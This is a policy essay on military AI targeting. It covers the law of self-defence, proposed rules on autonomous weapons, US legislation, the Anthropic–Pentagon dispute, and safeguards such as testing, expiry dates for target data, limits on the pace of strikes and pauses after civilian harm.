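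International law requires a state that defends itself to show that force is necessary and that its response as a whole is proportionate. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, suggests that AI could help predict whether an attack is coming and whether measures short of force would stop it. It might also estimate whether an aggressor will strike again, as some American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. But few wars are alike, so there is far less comparable data on them than on defendants. Real attacks are also rare, so even a good warning system could produce mostly false alarms, and a government that used force in response to one would be starting a war. Roscini himself doubts that anyone can turn an idea like a "reasonably available" alternative into code.

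AI might be more useful for keeping track of the total harm. Under humanitarian law, commanders judge proportionality one attack at a time, but the law of self-defence covers the whole response, including harm to soldiers, other countries and the environment. When the International Court of Justice considered the 1988 American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, it said it could not ignore the scale of the entire operation. Software that added up the deaths and damage each week could show a government how far its response had grown beyond the attack that provoked it.

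Roscini also counts speed among AI's advantages, since a state under cyberattack may have very little time to respond. Renic wants governments to keep the process somewhat inefficient so that people have time to argue. Both can be right, because a government considering whether to start a war seldom has to decide that quickly. The United States chose the date of its attack on Iran, and could have spent longer considering what it would do if the first strikes didn't end the war.

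## Which rules could keep both the gains and the restraints?

Rules about targeting could make an army less likely to hit the wrong building, or to strike so often that nobody has time to look at the evidence. They can't stop a government from starting a needless war. Most current proposals rely on human control, which means different things for a weapon that picks its own target and for software that recommends one.

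### Limits on autonomous weapons

Since 2021 the ICRC has urged states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict or explain, and any that attack people. Under its proposal, states could still use other autonomous weapons against objects, preferably only those that are military by nature, such as tanks. They would have to limit the area, duration and number of attacks, and keep the weapons away from civilians. A person would have to supervise each weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

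Most of these limits apply when staff choose the weapon, because they must consider how long it will search and who might come near it. Using the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would have broken at least two of these limits, since a petrol station isn't military by nature and this one was in a city. The ban on attacking people might not have covered the drone, because its software was searching for propane tanks.

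That ban would do the most to preserve a soldier's chance to spare someone. It would also limit armies the most, because a force whose radio links were jammed could no longer use autonomous drones to attack infantry. The ban would still allow autonomous defences against incoming missiles.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in March that the 128 members were starting the last phase of work on a non-binding text that could lead to negotiations. The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September, according to the UN (2026).

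Many governments wanted to go further. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a new treaty, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. Halfway through the existing treaty's review conference in November, the coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the count at 98, though supporting a binding agreement is a looser commitment than accepting a particular text. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the conference, the ICRC urged states to act.

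The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). States agreed only to more talks, aimed at producing rules by 2028, and one diplomat said that military powers had imposed many obstacles (Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). JURIST blames American and Russian opposition (*UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). AFP likewise describes both countries as reluctant, while most states favoured a binding agreement (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

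The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines and cluster bombs. Such a treaty would not bind the United States or Russia, though it might make their weapons harder to sell or defend in public.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would also leave out the software used in Gaza and Iran, because people approved the strikes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. When UN members discussed military AI more broadly in June, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned that civilian protection could weaken gradually as states began accepting statistical outputs instead of legal judgement.

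### The American directive and Britain's plans

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use. But Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

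A Pentagon official made a stronger claim to the American news site NOTUS, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is misleading if it means that a person approves every target, because an officer can exercise judgement by launching a weapon into a particular area and never see what it attacks. The Pentagon has disclosed little about its reviews, according to DefenseScoop (2026), so outsiders can't easily check how it applies the rule.

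In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he justifies this by arguing that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians, that earlier administrations slowed its adoption with needless bureaucracy, and that competitors use it with little regard for human oversight. The order also requires AI systems to be reliable, controllable and lawful, but its section on accountability concerns the privacy and civil liberties of Americans and does not mention civilians abroad.

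The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon has apparently not published a new version. Meanwhile, it is setting up a headquarters to speed the adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the headquarters should start operating by October 2027. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary can delegate available powers as needed.

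Britain's rule is about as flexible as the American one. Since 2022, its policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. In its 2025 defence review, the government promised a "digital targeting web" connecting sensors and weapons by 2027. Overton worries about human control in Britain's targeting plans and about the defence ministry's failure to record civilian harm. The two problems make each other worse, because without those records the ministry can't find out whether its level of human involvement was appropriate.

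### What Congress has proposed

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the six bills on military AI that came before the US Senate that year.

| Sponsors | What the bill would add |
|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Testing and certification, with systems sorted by how much human judgement they need |
| Schiff | A named commander who answers for each attack or class of attacks |
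| Slotkin | Bans on AI launching nuclear weapons, tracking people in the US, and killing without human judgement, with a waiver for the last |
| Gillibrand | Extra human review of uncertain outputs, and audit records for the riskiest uses |
| Kelly | Training so that commanders understand the weapon, and records of targeting decisions |
| Kelly and Cotton | A study of how AI affects soldiers' skills |

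In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this into its draft of the annual defence act. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft keeps Slotkin's three bans but drops her waiver. But the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of this technology.

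The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Kelly voted against it, partly because of its $1.15 trillion cost, although he had helped write its AI rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the new oversight measures (Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*).

The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it would extend the directive to software that helps develop targets, choose weapons or recommend attacks (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). That would bring Maven under the directive. The Senate draft also covers targeting software. In July, neither chamber had yet voted on its bill. After those votes, the House and Senate have to agree on one text, usually in December or January,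 so the strictest parts may be dropped.

Even the Senate's version might change little in practice. An officer approving 80 targets an hour may be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" every attack and still learn almost nothing about any target. Just Security finds that the bills don't settle how much time, information and independence an operator needs. Oliverio reports that witnesses before Congress also warned on 16 September that human approval may not be enough. The hearing was probably the one announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that can't pass laws.

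Congress could make the requirement more concrete by specifying what a review must include. For a planned strike, this might be evidence that did not come from the software, a minimum review time and a written reason for approval. An auditor could check all three, whereas "appropriate" judgement is very hard to audit. Officers would also need training to resist automation bias and permission to refuse approval.

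### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies have tried to set their own limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to remove its contract's restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance within the United States.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in a public statement in February. He said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might eventually be important for defence. He also said mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operated without human involvement. The department objected to a company dictating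 terms for military operations.

The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and faced legal battles. The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into a general policy. Without the government's approval, no company may be able to disable or materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes that this applies even if the company has safety concerns.

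The Pentagon has a good argument against letting suppliers keep control during a war. If a supplier switched off a system during a battle, soldiers could die, and voters can't remove a company's chief executive. But Anthropic was asking for limits in a contract, which a customer can read before signing. Allowing "any lawful use" also removes the kind of restraint in dispute, because the law permits much more violence than armies normally use.

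But a company's refusal is a weak safeguard if a competitor will take the contract. Anthropic's two restrictions also allowed Claude to recommend targets to people, as it reportedly did in Iran, so they would not have protected the school in Minab. Legislation would bind every supplier and the Pentagon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects the dispute to the Senate's proposed bans, which resemble Anthropic's restrictions.

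### Tests before use and expiry dates for data

Testing is meant to catch software that misidentifies targets before an army relies on it. Schiff's bill would require tests in realistic surroundings with civilians present. Slotkin's bill would allow a waiver for an autonomous weapon only if the weapon made no more errors than trained people doing similar work.

Maven would have failed such a comparison in its early days, when it was well behind human analysts. Its accuracy in identifying tanks fell to 30 per cent in snow, according to Just Security. An army that had tested it only in a desert would not have known this. An army therefore has to test a system in conditions like those where it will fight, and repeat the tests when the software or the surroundings change.

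If the number of strikes rises, the software has to be more accurate than humans to keep the number of mistakes from rising too. The tests should also measure the officer and the software together, because a good system can become dangerous if the officer stops checking its output.

Hardly anyone opposes testing in principle. The White House memorandum also calls for it, with standard methods due within 120 days. But the Senate would give much of the work to the Pentagon's independent test office, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds. If there aren't enough staff to apply strict standards, the standards would mostly delay new systems or lead officials to approve them without properly testing them.

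Testing Maven would not have revealed that the school in Minab was a school, because the mistake was in the database. An expiry date for target records would deal with this. If nobody had compared an entry with a recent image in the past six months, say, the site would drop off the strike list until someone did. Staff could use automatic cross-checks against public maps to decide which entries to examine first. The rule would apply mainly to buildings and other fixed sites, where a delay usually does little harm, and not to a missile launcher that an aircraft had just found.

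### A limit on pace

A stricter proportionality rule would limit the harm from each strike, but a force could still carry out more strikes than its staff could check. Just Security found that nothing in the bills dealt with pace and scale, and says the US military tends to resist such restrictions. The problem may grow. Small Wars Journal cites a report in The Economist that American engineers expect targeting systems to go from 400 targets to 5,000, a rate "beyond human scope".

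Instead of setting one maximum for every war, a government could tie the number of planned strikes to the number of trained reviewers:

planned strikes per day = reviewers × hours each works ÷ hours needed per target.

If each target needs four hours of review and each reviewer works eight hours a day, 100 reviewers can check 200 targets a day. A commander who wants to strike 400 has to find another 100 reviewers or postpone half the strikes.

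The limit would still allow a large campaign. Just Security cites an Airwars count of 17,000 targets hit by the United States and Israel in Iran over 40 days, a pace Airwars called nearly unprecedented. About 213 reviewers could have spent four hours on each target. Reviewing the first day's 1,000 or so American targets would have taken 500 people that day, or 50 people working for two weeks before the war. A pace of 5,000 targets a day would take 2,500 reviewers, and a government unwilling to employ them would have to accept a slower campaign.

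Deptula's warning about slow approval still applies to targets that move. If a rocket crew is about to fire on a town, more people could die during a four-hour review than in a mistaken strike. The limit should exempt attacks on forces that are fighting or about to attack. Commanders would be tempted to label too many attacks urgent, so outside auditors would need to check how often they used the exemption.

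An army could also meet the limit with reviewers who approve everything. Planting known errors in the queue would show whether they were checking. If they missed too many, the army would have to allow more hours per target, which would reduce the number of strikes.

### People whose job is to protect civilians

In 2022, after the Kabul drone strike and a series of press investigations, the Pentagon adopted an action plan on civilian harm. It created a centre to study how such harm happens and called for specialists in the commands that plan operations. Because planners often know much more about the enemy than about nearby civilians, the specialists were supposed to help them learn who lived and worked near a target. They were also supposed to suggest ways to reduce the danger and assess reports of civilian deaths.

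The policies still exist, but the resources for carrying them out have fallen drastically since early 2025, according to Just Security. The Pentagon cut the staff who looked for civilians while it was speeding up its search for targets, and Central Command's team had only one person left when the war with Iran began.

The administration argues more broadly that bureaucracy slows soldiers down, and some civilian-harm staff may have duplicated the work of military lawyers and intelligence officers. But studying civilian deaths and changing orders reduced the harm earlier in Afghanistan, which favours keeping such staff. These specialists might also get more from the new software than planners would, because they would use it to search for schools and clinics.

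Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep a central office on civilian harm, though it doesn't connect the office to the rules on AI. None of the Senate bills systematically requires the Pentagon to assess how an AI system might harm civilians before using it, and none deals with investigating a strike in which AI played a part.

### A pause after grave harm

The pilot of an airliner doesn't decide alone whether that model is safe to keep flying after a crash. Brian Hudson proposes a comparable rule for targeting software in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would lead to three things:

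- a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions
- an independent review of the data and the approval process
- a public explanation of the part the system played

Hudson borrows the idea from software engineering, where some teams stop releasing new features once failures exceed an agreed level. The ICRC has similarly recommended that armies retest or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their safety or legality. Hudson's rule is still a proposal, and he notes that the House defence bill doesn't contain it.

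The pause would have come too late for the children in Minab, because the strike happened on the first day. But the campaign lasted about 40 days, and other civilian buildings may have had equally old entries in the same database. A review in the first week could have looked for those entries.

Suspending Maven alone might not have helped, because staff would still have taken targets from that database, perhaps with less time to examine each one. So the pause should cover the kind of strike that went wrong, whatever software the staff used. After Minab, this would have meant delaying planned strikes on buildings until someone had checked each building against a recent image. Attacks on missile launchers could have continued.

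The investigation would also need two stages. The Pentagon's inquiry into Minab still hasn't produced a public report after nine months, and no army will suspend strikes for that long in a war. A small team from outside the chain of command could first spend a few days checking whether other targets shared the same fault. Commanders could resume the strikes once staff had corrected the fault, while a fuller investigation established who was responsible.

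The proposal's vaguest term is "grave". A rule that covered every civilian death would stop almost any air campaign, but one limited to proven crimes would never apply in time. One possible trigger is credible evidence that a strike killed ten or more civilians whom planners hadn't expected to harm. An enemy might invent such a case to win a pause, which is another reason to keep the first review short and limit it to one kind of strike. This trigger would not cover the deaths that Israeli commanders reportedly accepted in advance in Gaza, so lower limits on expected civilian harm would still be necessary.

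Public reporting would let outsiders judge whether these rules work. The Senate draft would create a repository of system failures and near misses, and the House bill contains a similar programme. Just Security warns that most of the bills focus on technical faults, so they may not show how those faults affected civilians. If software works as designed but relies on a false record, there may be no technical fault to report.

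A more useful report would say how many strikes used AI to propose the target, how many used it only to check one, and how many civilians died in each group. The Pentagon could publish these totals after a few months' delay without revealing its sensors or informants. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) want legislators to question defence officials about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm, and asking for these figures would be a good start.

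### If the enemy accepts no limits

The White House's concern about less scrupulous competitors is worth taking seriously. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states recently left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined it. Governments that gave up autonomous weapons might also reverse that decision once a dangerous neighbour had them.

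The duty to spare civilians doesn't depend on what the enemy does, but some of the proposed rules would burden an army much more than others. Checking that a building recorded as military is still in military use takes about an hour, and if the record is wrong, the check saves a missile as well as the people inside. Recording AI's role takes little effort, and testing software also protects an army's own soldiers. None of these measures gives an enemy much of an advantage.

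Governments could reasonably make a ban on autonomous attacks against soldiers depend on their likely enemies accepting it, while keeping limits on the attacks' area, duration and type of target until then. If an enemy jams every radio link and sends thousands of drones that need no operator, an army that keeps a person in charge of each attack may lose, and its own civilians may suffer for it. An enemy's refusal to accept the ban would still not excuse bombing a site based on a ten-year-old record.
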